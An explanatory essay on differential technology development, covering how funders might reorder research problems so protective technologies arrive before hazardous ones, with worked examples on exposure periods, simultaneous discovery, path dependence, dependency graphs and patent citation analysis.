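# Ordering research problems to shape which technologies develop first

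## What the proposal is and the concepts it uses

Differential technology development is a strategy for reducing the risks of new technology by having protective technologies arrive before hazardous ones. A *hazardous technology* is one whose arrival raises the risk under discussion. A *protective technology* lowers that risk by making the hazardous one safer, defending against it or replacing it. Writers have applied the strategy to fields including nanotechnology, biotechnology and advanced AI.

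Vaccines and ocean-going ships are a simple example. In the book chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to invent vaccines after they began long-range sea voyages. European ships reached the Americas some three centuries before vaccines existed, and the diseases they carried killed people on a vast scale. Sandberg argues that the New World would have escaped those pandemics if vaccines had come first. He adds that Chinese sources document smallpox inoculation from 1549 and that the practice may be several centuries older, so at least one form of protection did not have to wait for modern biology. His conclusion that the New World would have escaped is a little too strong, because ships' crews would still have had to carry the vaccine, keep it usable and give it to people whom many of them had come to conquer. But inventing vaccines first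 would have made protection possible.

### Bostrom's definition and its reformulation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strategy in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, using the older form "differential technological development". His argument began with the claim that, in a world of many independent states and limited surveillance, nobody can fully enforce a ban on a commercially attractive technology, at least if it needs no rare materials or large plants. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone.

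Bostrom wrote that people can still influence "the rate of development of various technologies and potentially the sequence" in which they arrive. He therefore proposed delaying dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while holding back biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it meant having defences in place before many independent powers could attack, because a secret that many share is very hard to contain. He also preferred superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. Bostrom wrote "potentially" because he was surer that people can change the rate than the sequence, but a large enough change in rate also changes the sequence.

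Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) restated the idea in *Differential technology development*, a preprint that Sandberg co-wrote. Its first version called for "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". Bostrom had sorted technologies into dangerous and beneficial. The new wording focuses on whether one technology reduces the risk of another, and which of the two is ahead. If a funder brings both forward by five years, the gap between them stays the same. Their main example is low-emission energy, which governments promoted long after fossil fuels had spread everywhere, and Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that the approach can be useful even late in the life of a harmful technology. The new wording does not settle which technologies reduce risk and which increase it. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological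 Development*, finds the answer ambiguous even for vaccines and missile shields.

The claims for the idea have since become more modest. The preprint first presented it as a "principle" of responsible innovation. A December 2023 revision presented it as one lens for generating policy options, which officials would then weigh against broader considerations. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, also renamed the idea.

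### If every technology arrives anyway

A sceptic might reply that order matters little, since humanity will get all these technologies sooner or later. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a strong version of this premise, called the *technology completion conjecture*. It holds that people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively stop. The conjecture concerns capabilities, such as flight, rather than particular machines. On this account, a capability that funders neglect will still arrive, either by an indirect route or because general progress makes the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

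Bostrom named two ways he could be wrong. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people try. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while research continues elsewhere. Sandberg cites Charles Babbage's programmable calculator, an idea from the 1820s that engineers had mostly built by 1991. But historical examples like this can't settle whether Bostrom is right, because a list of old ideas that were eventually realized leaves out those that haven't been.

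If the conjecture is true, it determines which capabilities people end up with, but not when. If a hazardous technology arrives before its protective counterpart, the time between the two arrivals is the *exposure period*, and its length strongly affects the risk. If a hazard brings a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in each year without protection, the chance of catastrophe over an exposure period of ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. Over two years it is about 2 percent, even though the same two technologies arrive in both cases. A large enough catastrophe would also end the research that the conjecture assumes will continue.

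The order in which technologies arrive can also have less obvious lasting effects. Sandberg notes that the first technology tends to attract the investment, set the standard and gather the users, and that it shapes public attitudes and the law for whatever follows. In his second counterfactual, if space rocketry had come before nuclear weapons, people might have had settlements off Earth by the time they could destroy themselves on it. This example is weaker than the vaccine one, because a world with mature rockets could also have sent a nuclear warhead across an ocean as soon as it built one.

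### Three kinds of protective technology

Sandbrink, Hobbs and their co-authors divide protective technologies by how they act on the hazardous one. Sandbrink and colleagues give short definitions in *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, a post announcing the preprint.

A safety technology modifies the hazardous technology itself. Sandberg's example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that the United States introduced in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The armed forces resented the locks, installation lagged for years, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features often fail when engineers add them late, so timing also matters within a single project.

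A defensive technology lowers the risk and leaves the hazardous technology as it is. Fully developed quantum computers will be able to break much of the encryption in use today. Cryptographers are therefore developing encryption that withstands such an attack, and it protects people without altering any quantum computer. (Sandberg's own illustration of this category is the seat belt, which fits less well, because a seat belt is part of the car.)

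A substitute technology, such as the replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals, provides the same benefit with less risk than the technology it replaces. A substitute can come late and still do good if people switch to it, whereas new encryption has to be in place before anyone has a machine that can break the old encryption.

### From technologies to research problems

These definitions concern whole technologies, but nobody can work on a whole technology directly, so people work on problems. Emanuel Swedenborg observed in 1714 that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight. An engineer of his time would not have known where to start with "build an aeroplane", but could have started on "build a motor that delivers this much force per kilogram", and such a motor would have been useful in other machines too.

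A *research problem* is a technical question specific enough that people can agree whether someone has solved it. One example is predicting from a protein's sequence whether it is toxic, with an error rate below 1% on a test set that nobody has seen. "Make biotechnology safe" is too vague to qualify.

The remaining terms are easiest to explain with an example. Companies make DNA to order, and a malicious customer could use them to obtain dangerous material. Sandberg thinks that comparing orders with lists of known pathogens is not enough and that better screening will take new research. The example uses two hypothetical technologies, a protective one that judges an ordered gene by what the gene would do, and a hazardous one, software that designs harmful genes that appear on no list. The durations below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

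The screening tool needs a method that predicts a gene's function from its sequence, which will take researchers six years to develop. The method must then be tested in the laboratory, which takes another year. The tool also needs a way for suppliers to compare orders without revealing their customers' secrets, which takes two years and can be developed at the same time. A *dependency graph* is a diagram of these requirements, with arrows from each problem to whatever has to wait for it. The longest chain in it, prediction followed by testing, takes seven years. This chain is the *critical path*. It determines when the tool arrives, so any delay on it delays the tool.

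Some of the testing year is *serial time*, the calendar time that research needs however many people work on it, because each step has to wait for the one before. Adding researchers doesn't make cells grow faster, and one round of experiments has to finish before anyone can plan the next.

The design software also needs the prediction method, and in this example it is ready as soon as the method is, in year six. Prediction is therefore a *shared problem*, one that both a hazardous and a protective technology depend on. *Coupling* is the degree to which work towards one technology also brings another closer. Here coupling is complete for work on prediction and absent for work on testing. The table shows what would happen if a funder sped up work on each problem.

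| What the funder does | Screening arrives | Design software arrives | Exposure period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 7 | Year 6 | 1 year |
| Cuts the order-comparison problem from two years to one | Year 7 | Year 6 | 1 year |
| Cuts the prediction problem from six years to four | Year 5 | Year 4 | 1 year |
| Cuts testing from one year to six months | Year 6.5 | Year 6 | 6 months |

The dull problem of testing is the one worth funding, perhaps by preparing the cells and agreeing on the test protocol before the method exists. Prediction is the hardest problem and lies on the critical path, but solving it sooner brings both screening and the hazard forward by two years, so the exposure period stays the same length.

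This is a miniature *trajectory analysis*, which means working out what solving one research problem would enable, when and for whom, and how work done now changes those dates. "For whom" matters because a few suppliers would run the screening tool, while the design software might reach anybody with a computer. A real analysis is much harder, because nobody knows the durations and a solution may enable things nobody thought to put on the graph. *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use* gives the example of metallurgy, which nuclear weapons depended on, though the scientists who studied metals probably didn't suspect it.

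### Other meanings of "trajectory", and the missing procedure

Economists already use a similar term, "technological trajectory", for something else. Giovanni Dosi introduced it in 1982 to mean the direction of advance within a technological paradigm. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) describes a paradigm as a body of knowledge that practitioners share, together with their problem-solving habits and a basic model of the product. For aircraft, the trajectory is the path that measurable features such as speed, range and take-off weight follow as engineers improve on the basic model. Dosi's term describes a regularity in how one technology improves, whereas trajectory analysis starts from a single unsolved problem and looks ahead to the several technologies that its solution might serve. Cimoli and Dosi also hold that a paradigm constrains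 the rate and direction of change regardless of what the market rewards. If they are right, some sequences will be hard to change with funding.

*Technology Trajectories and the Selection of Optimal R&D Project Sequences* uses the term in a third sense, which is closer to the proposal. There, a technology trajectory is the order in which a firm carries out projects that draw on the same underlying technology, where success in one can raise the firm's capability for the next. This formal treatment of ordering covers a firm arranging its own projects, but a funder worried about a hazard also has to consider other people's projects.

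The literature on differential technology development calls for trajectory analysis but doesn't provide a method for it. Sandbrink, Hobbs and their co-authors argue that the strategy depends on being able to anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing, and judge that people can sometimes do both. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, sets out steps for governments and funders: choose the areas that matter, find the technologies in them that favour defence, develop some of those first or faster, and plan in advance how to get them to defenders. These steps help with choosing among technologies but give no guidance on the research problems behind them. An undated forum post, *Research differential technological progress and trajectory changes*, presents using the idea to set priorities as the central open question and describes research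 on it as scarce. A standard procedure for analysing a research problem in this way is hard to find.

### Who could use it

Sandbrink and his co-authors had governments, philanthropic funders and companies in mind. Governments can both fund and regulate research, while philanthropic funders can mostly only pay for it. A laboratory decides what its staff work on and what it publishes, and an individual researcher decides what to work on for the next few years.

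None of them needs everyone else's consent to speed up a protective technology. If twenty funders judge a project independently, and each has a one-in-ten chance of backing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. One willing funder is enough to start a project, though perhaps not to finish it. By the same calculation, if twenty laboratories each have a one-in-ten chance of pursuing a hazardous project, at least one probably will. Sandberg and others call this the unilateralist's curse, and Sandberg points out that it becomes a blessing when the project is a good one.

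Whoever the user is, the questions come in a fixed order, because a discouraging answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless:

1. Is the order of these technologies still open to change?
2. Which problems does each technology depend on, and which of them lie on its critical path?
3. When will researchers solve each problem if nobody intervenes?
4. What else would a solution make possible, and for whom?
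5. Which problem, if any, is worth speeding up or slowing down?
6. What means does this particular user have of moving it, and how well have those means worked before?

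## How far the order of discovery is open to change

A funder who wants to change the order in which researchers solve problems first has to know whether that order can change. One reason to doubt it is that people often make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for telephone patents at nearly the same time. If somebody else is always close to making the same discovery, its date depends mostly on the general state of knowledge, and hiring or losing one scientist shifts it by a few months.

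### Counting simultaneous discoveries

In "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that histories of science credit to several people working independently. The sociologist Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, called such discoveries *multiples* and argued that all discoveries are multiples in principle. He thought that when a discovery has only one discoverer, it is usually because the others stopped when they heard about it. Brooke, writing in the *London Review of Books*, says one of the more plausible arguments for this view is that scientists worry a great deal about priority, which makes sense if rivals are close behind.

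Merton's claim is hard to refute, because a defender can explain any lone discovery by saying that others stopped work when they heard of it. Discoveries that stayed secret are a better check, since nobody could have heard of them. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recalls Merton's example of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many findings unpublished that others later rediscovered. Cavendish established the law of electric force in the early 1770s, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published it in 1785. Cavendish also found what is now Ohm's law in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827. Science did not need Cavendish for either law, as Merton would expect, but Ohm's law took 46 years to reappear, and a delay that long could affect whether a protective technology arrives before a hazardous one.

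Lists of multiples also leave out the discoveries that nobody made. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men who each reach at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some men grab the same apple, and some apples stay on the tree. The number of hands on each apple follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when many independent attempts land at random on many targets. Price compared this pattern with 264 multiples that Merton and Elinor Barber had collected.

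| Discoverers per discovery | Price's apples, out of 1,000 | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknowable |
| 1 | 368 | Not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

Price's model closely matches the counts of discoveries made by two, three and four people, but predicts too few made by five or more. In the model, 368 of the thousand apples, which represent possible discoveries, are never picked. The counts that seem to prove that discoveries are inevitable therefore also fit a world in which people miss more than a third of what they could find. This is only an illustration, since the fit depends on Price's choice of a thousand apples.

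Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for multiples, which they identified as papers that had independently displaced the same older reference in later citations. They found that breakthroughs usually come in multiples, and they read this as support for Merton. But their counts have the same long tail as the much smaller count above. They follow a power law, in which a few discoveries have a great many discoverers. Price assumed that attempts at a discovery are independent of each other, and here they are not. A plausible reason is that many scientists work on the same famous problems. If so, the average rate of rediscovery is a poor guide to the rate for any particular problem.

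The method can both overcount and miss simultaneous discoveries. It overcounts when two papers displace the same old reference but report different things. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that the underlying citation measure can also hide real cases. If one co-discoverer cites the other, the measure misclassifies every later study that cites both.

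Later users of Merton's work tend to leave out a condition he put on the inevitability of discovery. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Nobody therefore knows how many scientists must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. If funders reduce the number working on it, perhaps to avoid "wasteful duplication", the discovery may stop being inevitable, at least for a while.

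The number of groups working on a problem can greatly change the chance that it is solved by a given date. If each group has a 20 percent chance of solving it within ten years, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36 percent with two groups and about 93 percent (1 − 0.8¹²) with twelve.

### How often a discovery has a backup

A list of multiples establishes that independent discovery happens, but not how common it is. For that, someone has to start from all the discoveries in a field and count how many had a second discoverer. The economist Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts, and the rates are low:

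- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 percent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. Only 1.2 percent said it had already happened on their current project. If people were on average halfway through, the risk per project was about 2.5 percent.
- Structural biologists deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had worked on the same protein between 1999 and 2017. This happened for 2.9 percent of proteins.
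- The United States patent office used to hold a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these between 1998 and 2014, while it granted patents on about 6.3 million applications from roughly the same period. Even if every proceeding involved a true coincidence, the rate was about 0.02 percent.

Clancy then estimates what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54 to 67 percent. If the 2 to 3 percent applies to each two-year period instead, the chance rises to 74 to 82 percent.

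These estimates treat all ideas alike and hold the chance constant for two decades, and Clancy flags both assumptions. The rate of collisions also understates how replaceable researchers are, because they avoid topics where they know a rival is ahead, and some would move in if the rival quit. Clancy's main conclusion is that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas that people expect to be big and uncommon for the rest, which fits the long tail in the citation data.

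Wars have separated scientists for long enough to show what each side studies on its own. During the First World War, the share of citations going to papers from enemy countries fell by 85 percent. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy describes, compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their subjects grew less similar each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subfields that Americans had barely studied. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, before a Soviet colleague told him how much work Soviet mathematicians had done on such problems.

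So two groups with similar training and shared knowledge can go in different directions for decades. But Clancy also notes that the arrival of Soviet mathematics had no obvious large effect on the overall quality of the field in America. The Americans had been solving other problems in the meantime, as one would expect if the order of discovery can vary much more than the total amount of progress.

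### Inventions that waited

Some inventions came long after people had the materials for them. René Laennec made the first stethoscope in 1816 by rolling up a sheaf of paper and listening to a patient's chest through it, which any physician with paper could have done centuries earlier. A defender of inevitability can fairly reply that the invention required ideas as well as paper. Doctors could learn little from chest sounds until they started to match symptoms in the living with damage they found at autopsy, so people who call an old invention "possible all along" are often judging with hindsight. But a few people with funding could have worked on that missing idea earlier.

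The order in which two technologies develop is much more open to change when they come from unrelated fields than when they come from the same one. Sandberg's pairing of vaccines with ocean-going ships is an example of unrelated fields. Suppose that two fields each contain three problems that researchers have to solve in a fixed sequence. Of the 720 orders that would be possible without this constraint, 20 remain, from finishing one field before starting the other to alternating between them. Even if Merton is right that every discovery will come, and each field has only one possible sequence, nothing in the fields themselves determines which one moves faster.

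### How an early lead can last

The order of events can also matter because early choices change what later people find worth doing. Economists call this *path dependence*. W. Brian Arthur gave the standard account in "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" (1989). A technology has *increasing returns* when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, because engineers learn from using it, suppliers appear and buyers come to trust it.

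In a hypothetical example, design A is worth 10 to its first buyer, and each sale adds 1 to its value for the next buyer. Design B is worth 6 at first, but each sale adds 3.

1. The first buyer compares 10 with 6 and chooses A.
2. The second buyer compares 11 with 6, because A has improved and B has not. The gap has grown.
3. Every later buyer also chooses A, although B would have been worth more from the fourth sale onwards if buyers had started with it.

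A small early subsidy would have changed this outcome. A funder could pay the first buyer 4 and the second buyer 1 to choose B, plus a token amount to break the ties. The third buyer would then choose B without a subsidy, since B offers 12 and A offers 10. After ten sales of A, the same switch costs 14 + 11 + 8 + 5 + 2, or 40.

In Arthur's main model, some buyers prefer design A and others prefer design B, and they arrive in random order. If enough buyers who prefer A happen to arrive early, A improves so much that buyers who prefer B choose it too, and from then on its lead only grows. Nobody could have predicted the winner from the qualities of the two designs.

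The best-known application of Arthur's theory is to nuclear power. Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) used it to explain why most power reactors rely on ordinary water, known as light water, to cool the core and slow the neutrons. According to NEI Magazine, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the early years, and factors outside the technology largely decided the choice.

The United States Navy needed a compact reactor for submarines, so it invested heavily in developing light-water reactors. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, engineers adapted a naval design, and the plant at Shippingport in Pennsylvania started up in 1957. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices, some at a loss, and gained more experience with the technology. Cowan argues that by the time competing designs were ready for the market,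 light water was too well established to displace. France abandoned its own gas-cooled design in favour of light water in 1969.

Cowan reports that light water was widely thought inferior to its rivals. The blog post *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) goes further and calls it regrettable that light water blocked designs that were both safer and more economical. The evidence for how light water won is stronger than the evidence that its rivals were better, because they never had the same decades of development and nobody can compare mature versions of each. Britain did persist with gas cooling, but its Dungeness B plant, begun in 1965, did not supply power until 1983.

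The main consequence for the ordering of research problems is that, once a design has won, most work goes to the problems of that design. Engineers spent decades solving the problems of light-water fuel, pipes and safety systems, while leaving comparable problems in other reactors for later. A funder who wants those other problems solved has much more influence before a dominant design exists, but it is also harder then to know which design deserves support.

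### Why the usual order need not be the best one

Two economic models suggest that competition doesn't produce the best order of discovery, even leaving hazards aside, so there may be reason to interfere.

Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus, in "The Direction of Innovation" (2017), model firms that divide their researchers among possible inventions. The inventions differ in value and difficulty, and each one changes which inventions are available next. Competing firms choose badly because they race towards easy projects and neglect inventions whose benefits mostly go to others.

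Racing can lead firms to choose the less valuable invention, as another hypothetical example shows. Ten equal firms can pursue an easy invention worth 10 or a hard one worth 30, and either would make the other pointless. If all ten work on the same invention, their chance of making it each year is 50 percent for the easy one and 10 percent for the hard one. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the value today of putting everyone on the easy invention is 0.5 × 10 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 9. For the hard one, it is 0.1 × 30 / (0.1 + 0.05), or 20, so society should wait for the hard one. But a single firm has a tenth of the researchers, so it expects to earn 0.5 a year from the easy project and 0.3 from the hard one. A firm that pursues the hard one will also probably lose everything when a rival finishes the easy one first, so all ten work on the easy invention.

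Firms also neglect benefits that they would share with others. Suppose that one project pays its inventor 6 and leads nowhere. An equally difficult project pays its inventor 3 but opens up later work worth 20, which all ten firms have an equal chance to capture. A firm values the second project at 3 + 2 = 5 and turns it down, although it is worth 23 in total. Test methods, measurements and shared data are often like the second project, and many protective technologies depend on them. Bryan and Lemus show that patents and prizes generally can't correct the direction of research, because the right reward for one invention depends on the value of inventions that nobody pursued.

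Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani, in "On the Direction of Innovation" (2021), find that competition puts too many researchers on the most valuable problems. A researcher who joins a crowded problem reduces everyone else's chance of solving it first, but doesn't take that loss into account. In their model this crowding persists over time, so researchers use up the best problems too soon and the ones left open are less valuable.

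In a one-round example, four researchers each choose between a problem worth 30 and a dull one worth 10. Each has a 50 percent chance of solving the chosen problem, and if several solve the same one, one of them at random gets the whole reward. If all four choose the valuable problem, the chance that someone solves it is about 94 percent, and each expects 0.94 × 30 / 4, or about 7. A researcher who moved to the dull problem would expect only 5, so nobody moves. Yet the fourth researcher adds just 1.9 to the expected value of work on the valuable problem. If one researcher moved to the dull problem, the total expected value would rise from 28.1 to 31.25.

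This qualifies Merton's defence of duplication but doesn't overturn it, because three researchers on the valuable problem are still better than one, and only the fourth should be working on something else. The same reasoning applies to scientists who compete for credit instead of money, as long as most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. Neither model includes inventions that harm third parties, so a large market for a hazardous technology is another reason that technologies can be developed in a bad order.

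### When temporary support is enough

A funder usually can't pay forever, so it matters whether a change of direction lasts. In "The Environment and Directed Technical Change" (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous model an economy where producers use a clean input and a dirty one, such as two kinds of energy, and scientists choose which to improve. Improvements build on earlier work in the same field, so scientists tend to go where the technology is already ahead and the market is larger. A dirty technology that starts ahead therefore stays ahead unless a government subsidises clean research until the clean technology overtakes it. After that, scientists keep improving the clean technology for their own profit, and the subsidy can end.

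The result needs the two inputs to be good substitutes. The *elasticity of substitution*, written ε, measures how readily buyers switch: it is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs they use when the relative price changes by 1 percent. Leaving aside differences in how hard research is in each field, and progress within the current period, the reward for clean research relative to dirty research is

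(A_clean / A_dirty)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)),

where A is the productivity of each technology and α is the share of machines in producing each input. Take α as one third and a clean technology half as productive as the dirty one. If ε is 3, clean research pays 0.5^(4/3), or about 40 percent as much as dirty research, so scientists avoid it until someone helps it to catch up. If ε is 0.5, the inputs are complements, which buyers want together. Clean research then pays about 26 percent *more*, because the backward input is holding everything up. Scientists return to whichever technology lags, so a temporary subsidy can't shift them permanently.

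With these numbers, if ε is between 1 and 1.5, temporary support permanently redirects research, but dirty production still grows with the economy. Preventing the environmental disaster in the model then requires a permanent policy.

Substitute technologies such as low-emission energy come closest to the favourable case. A safety or defensive technology is more like a complement, since a coded lock for a weapon is needed only if the weapon exists. Demand for it may grow on its own as the hazard spreads, but that can be too late, and a funder shouldn't count on a few years of support to start a lasting shift. The model also assumes that progress in one field doesn't help the other. When two technologies are closely coupled, support for the cleaner one also advances its rival.

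### Signs that a date can be moved

These findings suggest some things to check before spending money on a particular problem.

| What to check | Easier to move | Harder to move |
|---|---|---|
| Groups at work | One to three | A dozen or more, in a race |
| Prerequisites | Available for years, but unused | Missing, or only just available |
| Reward for a solution | Few buyers and little prestige | A large market or a famous prize |
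| What the work is waiting for | People, money or agreement | Experiments that take a fixed time |
| Existing designs | None dominant yet | One dominant, with suppliers and trained staff |

These signs are inferences from history and from models, and nobody has calibrated them as a score. The first two are easy to misread. A problem may have few groups working on it because it is neglected, or because good people tried it and gave up, and Merton found that such failures are missing from the record. Finding the people who stopped and asking them why can help tell the two cases apart. If three competent groups stopped at the same technical obstacle, the prerequisites were not sitting unused.

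The DNA-screening example shows how the signs work together. Suppose twelve groups are trying to predict what a gene does from its sequence, and several of them are at drug companies that would profit from the answer. Two groups are preparing the laboratory protocol that would test such predictions for screening. Hardly anyone would buy the protocol, but the cells and instruments for it already exist. If each group again has a 20 percent chance of success over the period, a thirteenth prediction group raises the chance of a solution from 93.1 to 94.5 percent. A third protocol group raises it from 36 to 48.8 percent.

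The effect of delay is just as uneven. If one prediction group stops work, the chance of a solution falls by less than two percentage points, so a funder who wanted to delay prediction would have to persuade most of the field to stop. These figures assume that the groups fail independently. If all twelve use the same flawed method, adding a group with a different method could raise the chance of a solution far more than calculated.

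## Mapping which problems a technology depends on

Speeding up work on a problem helps only if that problem is holding up a technology. In the DNA-screening example, a quicker way of comparing orders would have changed nothing, because the suppliers would still have been waiting for laboratory tests. So before choosing a problem, a funder needs a dependency graph showing which problems the technology depends on. The simplest way to draw one is to start from the finished technology and work backwards through the problems that must be solved first.

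1. Define the technology so precisely that people could agree whether it exists. "Better screening" is too loose, but "software that catches 95 percent of harmful genes that appear on no list" will do.
2. Ask what a competent team would lack if it tried to build this today. Each missing piece becomes a point on the graph. Ask the same about each piece, and stop at problems that a research group could start on now.
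3. Mark how the arrows into each point combine. With an *all of these* link, the team needs every prerequisite. With an *any of these* link, one is enough.
4. Estimate how long each problem will take once its prerequisites are ready, then add up the times from the present onwards. Behind an "all of these" link, work starts when the slowest prerequisite is ready. Behind an "any of these" link, it starts when the fastest one is ready.
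5. Go back from the technology, following at each point the prerequisite that set the date, to trace the critical path. Every problem off it has some *slack*, the time it can slip before it delays the technology.

"Any of these" links are easy to miss, because people tend to draw only the route they know. Suppose suppliers could compare their orders either with a cryptographic method that takes two years to develop or through a trusted agency that takes five years to set up. If the cryptographers fall four years behind, the comparison is only three years late, because the agency is ready in year 5. Likewise, if a graph shows only one of two routes to a hazard, the hazard will look easier to delay than it is.

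### Three problems and two technologies

Suppose a hazardous technology, D, needs solutions to problems A and B, and its protective counterpart, P, needs solutions to A and C. Researchers start on all three problems now. A takes four years, B takes three and C takes six. D arrives in year 4, when A is solved, and P arrives in year 6, when C is solved, so the exposure period lasts two years.

| What changes | D arrives | P arrives | Exposure period |
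|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years |
| A takes one year less | Year 3 | Year 6 | 3 years |
| C takes two years less | Year 4 | Year 4 | None |
| B takes one year more | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years |
| A takes two years more | Year 6 | Year 6 | None |

Funding A to save a year would bring forward the hazard, D, but not the protection, P, even though P can't exist without A and A serves more technologies than B or C does. D is waiting only for A, while P has to wait for C until year 6 anyway. Saving a second year on A would have no further effect, because D would then be waiting for B.

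B has a year of slack, so delaying it by one year would not delay D. A three-year delay would move D to year 6 and close the gap. Somebody who tried a short delay first and saw no result might give up too soon.

Slowing A by two years also closes the gap, and it doesn't delay P. But it would delay every other technology that needs A, and nearly everyone working on A would have to agree, as with prediction in the DNA example. Speeding up C by two years closes the gap without either drawback.

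A funder can't decide what to do about a problem just from knowing that it is shared, because the effect of solving it sooner depends on which critical paths it lies on. In the DNA example, the shared problem of prediction lay on both critical paths, so solving it sooner left the exposure period unchanged. Here the shared problem lies only on the hazard's critical path. A shared problem can also lie only on the protective technology's critical path. Suppose that A takes six years, that P needs two more years of testing after A, and that D can't arrive until B is solved in year 7. P then arrives in year 8. If A takes a year less, P arrives in year 7 together with D, and the exposure period disappears.

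In general, solving a problem sooner lengthens the exposure period if the problem is only on the hazard's critical path, and shortens it if the problem is only on the protective technology's critical path. If it is on both or neither, the length stays the same. This rule is reliable only for small changes, since a large one can make a different chain of problems the longest. Nobody knows exactly how long each problem will take, so there is only some probability that a real problem is on the critical path.

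### Reading the order from patents

The patent record is one place to look for the dependencies between problems in a real technology. A patent cites earlier patents that it builds on or resembles, so the patents in a field form a network from older inventions to newer ones.

*Main path analysis* identifies the chain of citations that connects the most work in such a network. Martinelli, in *An emerging paradigm or just another trajectory?*, traces the method to Hummon and Doreian, who applied it to scientific publications in 1989. In a simple example with six patents, patent 3 cites patents 1 and 2, patent 4 cites patent 3, and patents 5 and 6 both cite patent 4.

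1. Count the routes from the earliest patents to the latest ones. There are four, because each of the two earliest patents leads to each of the two latest.
2. Score each citation by the number of routes that use it. All four routes use the link between patents 3 and 4, so it scores 4. Every other link scores 2.
3. Begin at each of the earliest patents and follow the link with the highest score at every step.
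4. Add up the scores along each resulting chain and keep the chain with the highest total. Here the totals tie at 8. Martinelli notes that ties are common in practice, mostly between chains that share their middle part.

The economist Bart Verspagen added the fourth step in a 2007 study of fuel cells, in which he identified lines of research that had declined and others that had emerged. Martinelli applied the method to 6,214 patents on telephone switching and related equipment, and also read the patents on the main path to see what problems the engineers thought they were solving. She warns that the method ignores citations to patents outside the chosen set. The choice of patents therefore partly determines where the chains begin and end.

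Wind turbines are a good test of what a funder can learn from this method, because their basic design stayed the same for decades. In *How a Product's Design Hierarchy Shapes the Evolution of Technological Knowledge*, Huenteler, Ossenbrink and colleagues (2016) studied a network of 11,330 inventions and 41,268 citations covering 1973 to 2009. They selected the 494 inventions that carried 95 percent of the total weight, and two engineers independently sorted these by turbine part.

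They found that inventors focused on different parts of the machine in sequence. The rotor accounted for about three quarters of the weight until 1984, then an average of 3 percent over the next two decades. The power train, which turns the rotation into electricity, rose from 16 percent in the early 1980s to 91 percent in the late 1980s, and was still 78 percent in the late 1990s. Grid connection led in 2000–2004 with 46 percent. The tower, foundation and housing came last in the sequence, with 32 percent in 2005–2009.

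Huenteler and colleagues had also interviewed people in the industry to find out which turbine parts affect the largest number of features buyers care about. The rotor came first, then the power train, the tower and housing, and the grid connection. Inventors followed this order except that they turned to the grid before the tower. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Power trains and grid connections both draw on electrical engineering, so the same people could move from one to the other. The first grid compatibility rules also appeared in the late 1990s, just as attention shifted to the grid.

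The patents don't establish that engineers had to solve the rotor's problems before they could work on the grid connection. Generators, gearboxes and towers were already available from other industries when the period began. An engineer in 1980 could probably have worked on connecting wind farms to the grid, but there were few wind farms to connect. Citations can't distinguish problems that nobody could solve yet from problems that nobody had a reason to solve. If the new rules did help bring grid work forward, the order depended at least partly on incentives.

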